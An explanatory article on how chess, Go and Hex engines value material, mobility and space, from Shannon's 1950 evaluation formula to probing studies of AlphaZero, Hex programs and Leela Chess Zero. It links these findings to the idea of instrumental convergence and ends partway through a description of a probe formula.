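# Learned evaluation of material, mobility and space in chess and Go engines

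## How chess and Go engines judge positions, and the question about power

Chess and Go engines are computer programs that choose moves in those games. In Go, two players place stones on a grid and compete for territory, the empty points a player has surrounded and will score. For decades, programmers wrote down by hand what makes a chess position good. Since the late 2010s, the leading engines have learned this instead, several of them through self-play, which means training on games the system plays against itself. Researchers who examined these systems found traces of quantities that human players use: material (the pieces each side has, weighted by their usual worth), mobility (how many moves or squares a side's pieces have available) and space (in chess, the safe squares a side controls behind its pawns).

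Mobility is a count of options, so the findings are relevant outside board games. Many writers on AI safety accept instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals make the same means useful. Freedom of action is a standard example of such a means. An engine with winning as its only goal and a stored preference for having more moves would be a small example of instrumental convergence in a system that people can inspect. Whether any engine fits this description depends on what its evaluation is for and where its numbers come from.

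### Why an engine has to estimate

Chess programs have to judge positions because they cannot calculate every possible game to its end. In principle, a program could list all continuations and work backwards from the results, since every game ends after finitely many moves in a win, a loss or a draw. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) showed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* why this is impractical. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side opens roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves has about 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Storing the right move for every position is also impractical, because there are around 10⁴³ positions.

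Shannon's alternative was to look a few moves ahead and then estimate. The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a rule that gives a position a number for how good it is for one side. He offered one as an illustration. If Δ stands for White's count minus Black's, it comes to:

score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + further terms

K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count three kinds of weak pawns: doubled (two on one file), backward, and isolated from any neighbour. M is mobility, which Shannon suggested measuring as the number of legal moves. The king's value of 200 is artificial, and large enough for checkmate to outweigh everything else. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 his own rough estimates.

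The program uses minimax to choose a move from these numbers. It picks the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent always answers with the reply that is worst for the program. Shannon's small example has three moves for White and three replies to each. The worst reply leaves White with +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first. Deeper searches alternate maximum and minimum in the same way, but the number of positions grows quickly. Searching three moves ahead for each side means evaluating about 10⁹ positions, which takes more than a quarter of an hour at a microsecond each.

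A perfect player would not need most of this formula. If search reaches the end of the game, a position is won, drawn or lost, and the number of legal moves along the way is irrelevant. Mobility matters in the evaluation only because search stops early. Shannon wrote that the function should capture "long term" advantages, those likely to outlast the variations the machine calculates. His appendix lists candidates, including a separate entry for mobility. The heading "Commitments, attacks and options" covers pieces that have few moves because they are needed for guarding, attacks that give a player the option of exchanging, and pins that immobilise a piece.

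Shannon treated the link between having more moves and winning as a generalisation from many games, not a theory. He thought such principles had "a kind of statistical validity" and expected counterexamples to all of them. He thought the weights should come from experiment, and sketched a higher-level program that would adjust them according to the results of the machine's own games, though he considered the methods then available impractical. Eliot Slater's *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, from the same year, drew on master games from events between 1914 and 1933. Slater proposed cutting Shannon's list down to material, structure and function, with weights calculated from positions of known value.

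### Stockfish's terms, and one position worked through

Stockfish, an open-source engine, is the best-known descendant of Shannon's scheme. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) uses the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8 as a catalogue of human chess knowledge. According to the paper, the material term gives each piece a preset value that changes with the phase of the game. The mobility term depends on the number of squares the pieces attack, and the space term on the number of safe squares for minor pieces (knights and bishops) on the second to fourth ranks of the four central files. Pawn structure, king safety, threats, passed pawns and several other features have their own terms, and for each the engine subtracts Black's score from White's.

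According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Space*, a safe square counts twice if it lies behind one of the side's own pawns, and the engine multiplies the count by a weight. The weight rises with the number of pieces the side still has and falls as files open up.

The source code of *pleco_engine 0.1.6*, a separate open-source engine, shows how mobility can be calculated. Its list of terms is nearly the same as Stockfish 8's, though its constants may differ. The program first defines a mobility area for each side, which excludes squares that enemy pawns control, the square of the side's own king, and the squares of its own pawns that are blocked or have barely advanced. For each piece, it then counts the squares in that area that the piece attacks and looks up a bonus in a table. A pinned piece gets credit only for squares along the line of the pin. Each bonus has a middlegame value and an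 endgame value, and the engine blends the two totals according to how much material remains.

The Danish Gambit is a good test case. In this old opening, White gives away pawns to get pieces out quickly. The moves are 1.e4 e5 2.d4 exd4 3.c3 dxc3 4.Bc4 cxb2 5.Bxb2. White now has five pawns against seven, with all other pieces still on the board. White's bishops stand on long open diagonals, while Black has made all four moves with the same pawn and has developed no pieces.

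Shannon's formula scores White's two-pawn deficit as −2 and subtracts another 0.5 for White's one isolated pawn, on the a-file. White would have 48 legal moves if it were White's turn, and Black has 29, so the formula adds 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 for mobility, which nearly offsets the two-pawn deficit. The total is −0.6.

The table-based method gives a similar picture. For the minor pieces it comes out as follows.

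| Piece | Squares counted | Middlegame bonus | Endgame bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| White bishop, b2 | 7 | 63 | 57 |
| White bishop, c4 | 7 | 63 | 57 |
| White knight, b1 | 3 | −2 | −10 |
| White knight, g1 | 3 | −2 | −10 |
| Black bishop, c8 | 0 | −48 | −59 |
| Black bishop, f8 | 5 | 51 | 42 |
| Black knight, b8 | 2 | −9 | −28 |
| Black knight, g8 | 3 | −2 | −10 |

In the middlegame column, White's four pieces total 122 and Black's total −8, a gap of 130. Engines of this family value a middlegame pawn at between 100 and 200 of these units, so the gap is worth about a pawn. In these tables, the value of an extra square depends on how many the piece already has, whereas Shannon used a flat 0.1. A bishop gains 36 units when a second square becomes available and nothing for an eighth. The heavy penalties are for pieces that can hardly move.

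Space is the number of safe central squares a side has, with squares behind its own pawns counted twice. A square is safe if none of the side's own pawns stands on it, no enemy pawn attacks it, and it is not both undefended and attacked by an enemy piece. White has ten safe squares, two of them behind the e4 pawn, and Black has six, none behind a pawn, so White leads 12 to 6.

If material, pawn structure and piece placement already put one side more than 1,500 units ahead, *pleco_engine* returns that score without counting mobility. A programmer wrote this exception into the code, having decided that mobility stops mattering when one side has practically won.

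### AlphaZero, and how Stockfish changed

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by the same procedure, has no such tables. Its evaluation function is a neural network that takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy network, or policy head, gives a probability for each possible next move. The value network, or value head, gives an expected game result. In the chess version that McGrath and colleagues studied, the two heads share a trunk of 20 layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers, called activations.

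The network guides a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a search that explores promising moves more often. Starting from the current position, the search walks down the tree and at each step takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result the move has had so far, P its probability from the policy network, N the number of visits to the position, n the number of visits to the move, and c a constant. A move with few visits and a high probability gets explored early, and one with poor results drops away. When the walk arrives at a new position, the value network supplies an estimate, which the search adds to the averages of all the moves along the path. In the training runs of McGrath and colleagues this happened 800 times before each move. For the first thirty plies (a ply is one move by one player) the program then drew its move at random in proportion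 to visits, to keep the games varied, and afterwards it played the most visited move. MCTS averages where minimax takes extremes, but the visits pile up on each side's best moves, so the averages drift towards the minimax answer.

Training begins from random parameters, without human games, piece values or mobility scores. The program plays itself, stores the games, and adjusts the network to predict the results and the moves that search preferred. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the targets for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. The value head learns to match the final result of the game, and the policy head learns to match each move's share of the search visits. As the network improves, the search improves too and produces better training targets.

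Stockfish 8 searches by minimax, skipping branches that cannot affect the result, and evaluates an enormous number of positions with a hand-written formula that is quick to compute, whereas AlphaZero evaluates far fewer positions, using a learned function that takes more computation.

Stockfish has since adopted learned evaluation too. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique, the efficiently updatable neural network or NNUE, to computer shogi in 2018. The network is fast enough for a minimax search because it is small and the engine recalculates only the part of its first layer that each move changes. According to Wikipedia's *Evaluation function*, a derivative of Stockfish had NNUE on 30 May 2020, and the official engine adopted it that August. *PAWN* puts the original Stockfish at an estimated rating of 2747 and Stockfish 18 at 3692, a gap at which the older program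 would be expected to win none of 100 games. Stockfish's later source code still uses a plain material count to determine when a position is lopsided enough to hand to a smaller network.

AlphaZero and the networks built on its design provide better evidence on the question about power than the first official Stockfish networks. Those Stockfish networks learned from evaluations that Stockfish had produced by searching, using a function that included a mobility term. If such a network shows a trace of mobility, it may have learned it from that function. AlphaZero and the networks like it did not learn from evaluations of this kind.

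### Stored value or fresh calculation

Something has instrumental value when it is valuable because it helps to reach a goal. Any value mobility has in chess is instrumental, since the rules award nothing for it. A system can take account of instrumental value in two ways. It can calculate that a certain move in the current position frees the rook, that the rook then reaches the seventh rank, and that this wins the game. Or it can apply a stored number that favours free rooks, without calculating what they lead to.

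We can call the standing number a compiled instrumental valuation, meaning an instrumental value that training has stored in a system so that it guides choice without being worked out from the goal each time. Shannon's 0.1 is similar, except that a human set it. Shannon chose it because mobile sides tend to win, a pattern found in master games, but the machine has only the coefficient and no access to the reason. Training on wins and losses could have stored a similar value in AlphaZero. This is plausible because the policy head learns by storing the conclusions of past searches so that the network can produce them immediately.

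A network may represent mobility without valuing it. The policy head must put its probability on legal moves, so, as McGrath and colleagues point out, the network has to carry the positions of the pieces through its layers. A network that represents where each piece can move has most of the information it needs to compute a mobility score. A network can also look ahead, computing the consequences of future moves within a single pass. Good play without external search therefore doesn't prove that a network relies on stored preferences.

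Four tests help to tell these cases apart. They are working criteria, with no standing in the literature as a set.

1. Prediction: does the feature predict the system's evaluation?
2. Intervention: does changing the feature's internal representation change the move?
3. Retraining: does the feature's weight change when the system trains under other rules or goals?
4. Persistence: does the feature go on steering play where it no longer helps to win?

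Prediction is the easiest kind of evidence to check and the weakest. A researcher computes mobility for many thousands of positions and measures how well it predicts the value head's output. But the features are correlated with one another. In the Danish Gambit position, the queen alone supplies 14 of White's 48 moves, so a side that loses its queen loses mobility along with material, and a network that used only material would seem to use both. The regression has to include the rival features, and even then it shows only correlation. The same is true of linear probes, which are simple linear models that read a concept off a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues say their own probing measures correlation and not causation "in any forms".

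Intervention gives better evidence of cause. Removing the mobility term from Shannon's formula lowers its score for the Danish Gambit from −0.6 to −2.5. The counterpart in a neural network is activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the internal activations to see how the output changes. Sandmann and colleagues did this to Leela Chess Zero with directions for concepts such as king safety, and the moves it chose changed. But if the direction for mobility also contains information about material or king safety, a changed move does not show which concept was responsible.

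Retraining an engine under different rules can help show whether it values mobility instrumentally, as a means of winning. If chess had a new rule that a player with no legal move wins, having few moves would become an asset, at least late in the game. If training had set the weight on mobility by its usefulness, retraining should shrink that weight or change its sign. A weight that did not change would have some other origin, such as the design of the network or the need to represent legal moves. Hand-written engines cannot pass this test by themselves, because someone has to edit the coefficient.

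A stored value still applies when it no longer helps to win, as Shannon's formula shows. The formula adds 0.1 to White's score for every legal move that Black loses, including the last. If Black's king is not in check at that point, the position is stalemate and the game is a draw. A program that calculated the value of restricting Black afresh from the goal of winning would stop short of that final move. A learned valuation can go wrong in the same way in positions unlike most of those it was trained on. Sandmann and colleagues report something close to this for safety. In some puzzles, the middle layers of Leela's network find the winning move, and the last layers replace it with a quieter one.

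## What AlphaZero's network encodes about material, mobility and space

AlphaZero never receives a mobility score, but its network might still compute something like one while producing its move probabilities and expected result. McGrath and colleagues searched for mobility and more than a hundred other concepts at every depth of the network and at successive stages of training. They also measured how closely the network's expected result follows six of these concepts. They published the study as a 2021 preprint and a revised 2022 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and the two versions differ in their findings on space.

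### How the probes work

The network takes in the current position, some earlier positions and details such as castling rights. It passes them through 20 blocks before the policy and value heads produce their outputs. Each block combines the numbers it holds for a square with those for nearby squares, so information about a distant piece arrives only after several blocks. If z is the list of 16,384 activations at one depth, the next block turns it into

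z + f(z)

where f is a function the block has learned. Because the block adds to z instead of replacing it, whatever the early blocks have worked out stays available further on, unless a later block cancels it.

McGrath and colleagues used the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation function, including mobility and space, as concepts, and wrote 116 more themselves, such as whether the playing side has both its bishops. They drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase's archive of human games, computed the concepts and the network's activations for every position, and removed duplicates. For concepts with a range of values, they trained the probes on 100,000 positions, chose settings on another 30,000 and tested on 30,000 more. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so rare concepts had fewer positions, but always at least 50,000.

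For each concept, at each block and each stage of training, they fitted a separate linear probe:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the following sum smallest, where c is the concept's true value in a position:

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The first part penalises errors and the second penalises weights. A larger λ pushes more of the weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. The network's own weights stay fixed. McGrath and colleagues deliberately kept the probes simple, because a powerful probe could compute mobility from any complete record of where the pieces stand, and its success would then not be evidence of what the network encodes.

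The score for a probe is r², measured on the test positions:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of c from its mean)

A probe that always guesses the average has an r² of 0, and a perfect probe has an r² of 1. If mobility scores had a standard deviation of 100 units, an r² of 0.75 would mean a typical error of 50 units. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0.

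High probe scores mean little without a baseline, so McGrath and colleagues ran the same probes on the raw input, to measure how much a linear model can extract without the network, and on a network with random weights, to measure how much comes from spreading the input over more numbers. Probes they trained on random labels scored zero everywhere.

The raw-input control is especially important for material. The input contains a separate map of the board for each type of piece and each side, so a linear probe can count queens by adding up the queen map, and can work out a simple material balance without the network. Mobility takes more computation. For example, a bishop on b2 can reach f6 only if c3, d4 and e5 are all empty, and a weighted sum over separate squares cannot express that condition exactly. If a probe predicts mobility much more accurately after ten blocks than from the input,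 those blocks have done part of the calculation.

The network's layers cannot add information about mobility, because the positions of the pieces in the input already determine the mobility score. They can only make the score easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues likewise interpret a rise in r² as an increase in the information available to an observer who can use only linear functions.

### Which concepts are readable, and when

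AlphaZero's training run lasted a million steps, each updating the network on a batch of 4,096 positions. From 64,000 steps onwards, a probe placed after ten blocks predicts Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75, which is high for a network trained without any input from Stockfish. Material differences account for much of the variation in Stockfish's scores, so a probe could predict the total well while missing much of the mobility term.

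For many of the individual concepts, the probes' r² is low at every depth until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it rises quickly through the first blocks and levels off around the tenth. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network finishes computing these concepts about halfway through its blocks, and that the later blocks either select moves or compute features that are not on their list.

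Mobility fits this timetable, as its r² rises sharply at around 32,000 steps, together with those of king safety and threats. McGrath and colleagues plot the mobility and space results in an appendix, but their text gives no r² for either that could be compared with the 0.75 for the total score. The evidence that the network makes mobility more accessible is therefore mainly the timing of this rise.

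Some Stockfish terms become harder to read in later blocks or later in training. A probe can recover material imbalance, Stockfish's bonus for particular combinations of pieces such as the bishop pair, from the early blocks but not from the last one. The threats term becomes more readable as AlphaZero improves and then less so. The material score becomes less predictable from the later blocks after about 100,000 training steps. Each block adds to what it receives, so when a concept fades, later blocks have either cancelled it or recoded it in a form that a linear probe misses. The two heads use only the last block's output, so they do not receive Stockfish's version of the concept in its earlier, readable form.

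A plausible reason is that the network has replaced Stockfish's static formulas with something closer to calculation. The probe for whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move keeps improving through all 20 blocks, and detecting such a mate requires looking at the consequences of a possible move. McGrath and colleagues found another sign of look-ahead in the errors of the total-score probe. Among the 0.05 per cent of test positions that it predicted worst, 12 had a probe score more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured as part of an exchange.

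They suggest that an evaluation has to do different things in the two engines. Stockfish extends its search during an exchange, so its formula can ignore an imminent capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, and its network then has to allow for the recapture. A number read from AlphaZero's activations can therefore combine a static assessment of the position with the result of a short calculation, which makes it harder to find a stored value in the network.

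Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated part of the probing on 12 successive versions of a publicly available Leela Chess Zero network with AlphaZero's architecture. Their results closely resembled those for AlphaZero. The network first learned to represent whether its side was in check, and soon afterwards threats to either queen. Pawn features were most readable in the earlier blocks. The eight chess concepts they tested included having more pieces than the opponent, but neither mobility nor space, so the replication supports the method and the finding about material more than the finding about mobility.

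A different type of network shows the same decline with depth. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studies a chess-playing transformer, the architecture that language models use. Its early layers matched human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but its deeper layers matched them less closely. Accuracy also dropped significantly in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places, making memorised openings useless. Concepts that a probe detects well in ordinary positions may therefore depend partly on patterns familiar from ordinary games.

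### Predicting the value output

The probes run from activations to concepts. To find out what the network's judgement depends on, McGrath and colleagues turned to the value head's output, v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. They tried to reproduce it from concepts alone, starting with piece counts:

v ≈ tanh(w_P ΔP + w_N ΔN + w_B ΔB + w_R ΔR + w_Q ΔQ + b)

Here ΔP is the playing side's number of pawns minus the opponent's, and the other differences are defined likewise. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and +1, as the value head's last step does. Suppose a pawn's weight were 0.2 and a queen's nine times that. One extra pawn would then move the prediction from 0 to about 0.2, and one extra queen to about 0.95. Further material would hardly change the prediction, since the game would already be practically won.

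Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives piece values in pawns. After 128,000 steps, these values had settled close to the conventional 3, 3, 5 and 9 of Shannon's formula. McGrath and colleagues fitted the model by minimising absolute errors because minimising squared errors, the more usual method, systematically gave piece weights that were too low. Aðalsteinn Pálsson and Yngvi Björnsson tried both methods on Stockfish's neural network in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023). Squared errors gave slightly lower values there too, but both sets of values were close to those in chess books, so the result does not depend on the choice of method.

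A model with only piece counts would rate the Danish Gambit as two pawns in Black's favour, however active White's bishops were. McGrath and colleagues therefore fitted a second model to six of Stockfish's broader terms: material, imbalance, mobility, space, king safety and threats. They divided each term by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. The weight on mobility is how much the predicted result changes, before tanh compresses it, when mobility rises by one standard deviation and the other five terms stay fixed.

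At the start of training, no weight differs reliably from zero. The two versions of the study give the following timings for the later changes.

| Concept | 2021 preprint | 2022 article |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Gains weight at 16,000 steps | Differs from zero at 2,000 steps |
| Mobility, king safety, threats | Gain weight from 32,000 steps | Differ from zero only after 8,000 steps, with substantial growth from 32,000 |
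| Space | Gains weight late, and only a little | Differs from zero at 2,000 steps |

The article's figures come from three training runs. Imbalance has a small weight at 32,000 steps but soon loses it, which fits the finding that probes cannot recover imbalance from the last block. According to ChessBase, the company whose game archive the researchers used, material also loses some importance later in training as concepts such as king safety gain it.

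Material comes before mobility in both versions, but the position of space differs. Some of this disagreement may be only apparent, because a weight can differ from zero with statistical reliability and still be tiny. Overlap between mobility and space probably also contributes. Pálsson and Björnsson describe both as ways of estimating how easily a side can manoeuvre its forces. When two predictors carry much of the same information, a regression can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on the fit. Stockfish's space term also shrinks as pieces leave the board, so it contributes little in endgames, however important it is in the opening. There is better evidence here that AlphaZero values mobility than that it values space.

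Mobility passes the prediction test because it predicts AlphaZero's expected result even when the regression also includes material and four other terms. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation. But the six terms omit much of what Stockfish 8 measures, including passed pawns and the placement of individual pieces. Well-developed positions usually have high mobility, so if the network responds to development, mobility's weight will include some of that response. For example, suppose an output depends only on an omitted feature, a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature raises the output by 1, and the feature has a correlation of 0.6 with mobility. A regression on mobility alone will then give mobility a weight of 0.6, even though mobility has no effect on the output.

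Even with more terms, the regression could not distinguish a stored valuation of mobility as a means to winning from fresh calculation. The value head estimates who will win, and sides with more mobility win more often, so any accurate estimate will rise with mobility on average, however the network arrives at it. A program that calculated every game to its end and reported the true result would have no use for a stored value for mobility, but a regression of its outputs on the same six terms could still give mobility a positive weight. AlphaZero's regression therefore shows that its judgements agree with the view that mobility is good, but not how the network reaches them.

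Running the same regression on the actual results of the games and comparing the weights could help narrow this down. If mobility had a larger weight in predicting the network's output than in predicting the results, calculation alone would not explain the network's emphasis on mobility.

### Kramnik's assessment and the choice of openings

Changes in AlphaZero's play give a partly independent check on the timetable. McGrath and colleagues took versions from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps and had each play 100 games against the next. Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the study and world champion from 2000 to 2007, assessed the games before seeing the study's other results. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version. The 64,000-step version won 79, drew 20 and lost 1 against the 32,000-step version. For the last pair, the article reports 52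 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which add up to only 80 games.

Kramnik found that after 16,000 training steps, AlphaZero valued pieces crudely and lost material in complicated exchanges. By 32,000 steps it evaluated material well, but it underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overestimated its own attacks. By 64,000 steps it had improved mainly in king safety. By 128,000 steps it was much better at judging which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material.

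Kramnik's account supports the finding that material comes first, but it supports the finding about mobility less strongly than the article suggests. McGrath and colleagues summarise his second stage as one in which "issues around mobility" arise, and they include king safety, attack and defence under that heading. Kramnik's reported comments are about king safety, which has a separate term from mobility in Stockfish and a separate weight in the regression. He is not reported as saying that one version was better than another at judging how many squares its pieces should have.

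AlphaZero also settles on sensible openings at about the same time. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy network spreads its probability almost evenly over the legal first moves. Over roughly the next 30,000 steps, it starts to favour the well-known ones. The combined probability of Black's four most popular replies to 1.e4 rises from 20 to 80 per cent. McGrath and colleagues link this to the value regression, suggesting that the network would reasonably learn the value of pieces first, then the advantage of mobile pieces, and then apply both to the opening. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but king safety and threats gain weight in the same period, so it does not show that mobility in particular caused the change in openings.

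A network can assign a much higher probability to one opening move than to another without the move having a corresponding advantage. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black can answer White's third move with 3...Nf6 or 3...a6, and many experts today consider the two equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the probabilities it gave these moves.

| Training run | Probability of 3...Nf6 | Probability of 3...a6 |
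|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Each run ended with a strong preference for one move, but the runs split evenly over which move that was. The policy network trains on the search's visit counts, so a tiny difference early in training can grow into a strong preference. Someone who examined only the second run could mistake the 92.8 per cent figure for a discovery about chess. The weights on mobility and material are more reliable because they are averages over several runs and still differ from zero.

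### Readable but perhaps unused

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge limits to probing beyond their caveat about causation. They write that reading a concept accurately from the middle of the network "does not determine how these concepts relate to the outputs". Their concepts fit the first half of the network best, but the moves are produced at the end. They also searched for features with an unsupervised method, which needs no list of concepts in advance, and note that most of the features it found in the later layers remain unexplained.

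A mobility probe could be reading only the information about legal moves that the policy head needs anyway, or something else that correlates with mobility. If mobility and material had a correlation of 0.7 in the test positions, a probe that recovered only material would still predict mobility with an r² of 0.49. The raw-input control helps because material can also be read from the input, so a rise above that baseline must come from something other than material, but the control does not identify what that is.

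Because the probes rely on Stockfish's definitions, they can also understate what a network encodes. Stockfish 8 counts the squares that a piece attacks, even those where it would achieve nothing. A stronger player might count only the squares that matter. If a network learned to do the same, its measure of mobility would improve but match Stockfish's score less closely. This may be why the threats term fades in the stronger versions of AlphaZero.

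A concept that can be read from a network may be unimportant to how the network plays. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) measures this importance directly in Stockfish's neural network. Pálsson and Björnsson trained handicapped versions of the network by removing every position with a certain feature from the training data, such as positions in which only one side had a pair of bishops. They then had the resulting programs play and used the loss of strength to measure the feature's importance. As a check, they included a feature they expected to be irrelevant, having exactly five pawns on dark squares.

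They concluded that a linear probe's accuracy is a "somewhat unreliable" sign of a concept's importance. Pálsson (2024), in *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, a thesis on explaining game-playing programs, describes probing results and importance as "only moderately correlated". Stockfish's network is small and shallow, and the features in these experiments were about which pieces are on the board, so the problem may be larger or smaller in AlphaZero. The warning still applies, especially to mobility, which a network needs to represent for other reasons.

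Nobody has published the same experiment for mobility in AlphaZero, and it would be harder to run. Researchers can leave positions with a bishop pair out of the training data, but every position has some mobility. It is more practical to change the network's activations and observe how its moves change. Sandmann and colleagues have done this for other concepts in Leela. They also measured how the moves that each layer favours would change Stockfish's mobility and space scores.

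### Concepts in use: the game of Hex

Another way to test whether a network uses a concept it represents is to set up positions in which a player has to apply the concept to win. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) did this for an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, and the first to build an unbroken chain between their two edges wins. There are no captures and no draws. Players learn to recognise patterns that guarantee a connection. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the bridge's owner fills the other to connect the pieces.

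Lovering and colleagues chose nine such patterns, seven that help a player and two that mark cells not worth filling. For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards on a 9×9 grid, with and without the pattern, and trained linear probes on every layer at successive stages of training. As a stricter control than comparison with the raw input, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way and trained probes on the scrambled boards too. The scrambling kept all the information but destroyed the shapes that matter in Hex. Each pattern's score was the probe accuracy on real boards minus the accuracy on scrambled ones.

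Lovering and colleagues then built 100 test boards for each pattern. On the boards for the seven helpful patterns, the opponent was about to complete a chain, and the program would lose unless it answered as the pattern required. By the end of training, it could use all seven to win. The probes also found these patterns in the network, so the program both represents the patterns and uses them competently, which the chess study could not establish for mobility. Lovering and colleagues note that this does not establish a causal link, because they did not show that when the network fails to recognise a pattern on a board, it also fails to play it there.

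Lovering and colleagues' most useful result for the question of stored values is the order of improvement during training. The program began to pass the tests about halfway through training, and its pass rate rose before the probes' accuracy did. The full program with search also improved before the policy network alone. They conclude that the tree search finds the patterns first and the network learns them later, as it trains to match the search's choices. The network could acquire a compiled valuation in the same way.

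The evidence for this order has a weakness. Lovering and colleagues dated the start of learning by the first rise of 5 per cent over the baseline, and a linear probe may miss a pattern that the network already encodes nonlinearly. The search also relies on the network's value estimates, so it is never fully independent of the network. Still, the network could have learned the patterns first through its value output, but the measurements do not suggest that it did.

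A network may learn the value of mobility in chess differently from how one learns the bridge in Hex. The benefit of a bridge appears within two moves, so a small search can find it. The benefit of an active bishop can take thirty moves to appear, and AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move will seldom reach that far. The network is therefore more likely to learn the value of mobility from the final results of games, through the value head. That would be closer to Shannon's method, in which a number stands for what has tended to happen in many games, and the network would store a value for mobility that no search had derived.

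The Hex program's failures are relevant to the persistence test. The two unhelpful patterns involve dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them, and captured cells, which one side effectively owns already. At the end of training, the program still filled such cells in 25 per cent of the tests. In one won position, it took more moves than it needed in 49 out of 100 continuations. It also used the helpful patterns less reliably when it was not forced to.

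Lovering and colleagues trace this to the training objective, which rewards winning but not winning quickly. Once nearly every move has an estimated value above 0.98, the estimates barely distinguish strong moves from pointless ones. The program had learned what the patterns are useful for, but it often didn't use them in won positions. If it had valued connected pieces independently of winning, it should have kept connecting them there. At least in this game, the preference seems to weaken once the result is no longer in doubt. The programmer of *pleco_engine* coded a similar effect for mobility by hand.

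## When Leela Chess Zero's preference for safe play overrides its look-ahead

An engine that can calculate the consequences of a move has less need for stored values such as a mobility bonus. Leela Chess Zero appears to use both calculation and stored values. Its network computes some future moves within a single pass, and it also has a general preference for safe moves. In some positions, the look-ahead favours a winning move, but the network picks a safe one instead. Researchers can observe this conflict between a stored preference and a calculation in these positions, but not in the AlphaZero probing results.

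### Future moves inside a single pass

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's network with its tree search switched off. Even without search, the network is strong enough that a bot playing only the policy network's moves has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

The version of Leela Chess Zero that Jenner and colleagues studied is a 15-layer transformer. It keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and in every layer 24 attention heads carry information between squares. The policy head scores a move using only the final numbers for the move's starting and landing squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store future moves in the numbers for their starting and landing squares.

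The test positions had to be hard to judge without calculation. They came from a set of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line. A puzzle was kept only if a much smaller network gave each of the player's winning moves a probability of at most 10 per cent, Leela gave each at least 50 per cent, and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles met these conditions. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

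The main technique was activation patching, which measures how much an output depends on the activations in one place. For each puzzle, the researchers made a corrupted copy that differed in one detail, such as an extra pawn, chosen so that Leela no longer favoured the winning move. They ran the network on both positions, then ran it on the original again with the activations for one square at one layer replaced by those from the corrupted run. If the winning move then lost probability, the replaced activations had carried information the network needed.

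They measured the loss in log-odds, which for a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). At layer 10, patching the square where the player's follow-up move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log-odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged 0.55. Leela's choice of knight move therefore depends heavily on what it has stored on h4, a square that matters only two plies later.

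One attention head, L12H12 (named for its layer and number), carries much of this information back to the first move. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which determine how much information each square receives from each other square. Jenner and colleagues set to zero only the weight through which g6 receives information from h4, or its equivalent in other puzzles. This lowered the log-odds of the winning move by over 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

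They also found 22 heads that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. In puzzles with longer solutions, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the follow-up square, and the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. A probe could detect mobility from such heads even if the network used them only to look ahead.

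Finally, they trained a probe to name the follow-up square. It gives each square y the score

(U h_y) · (V h_f) + c

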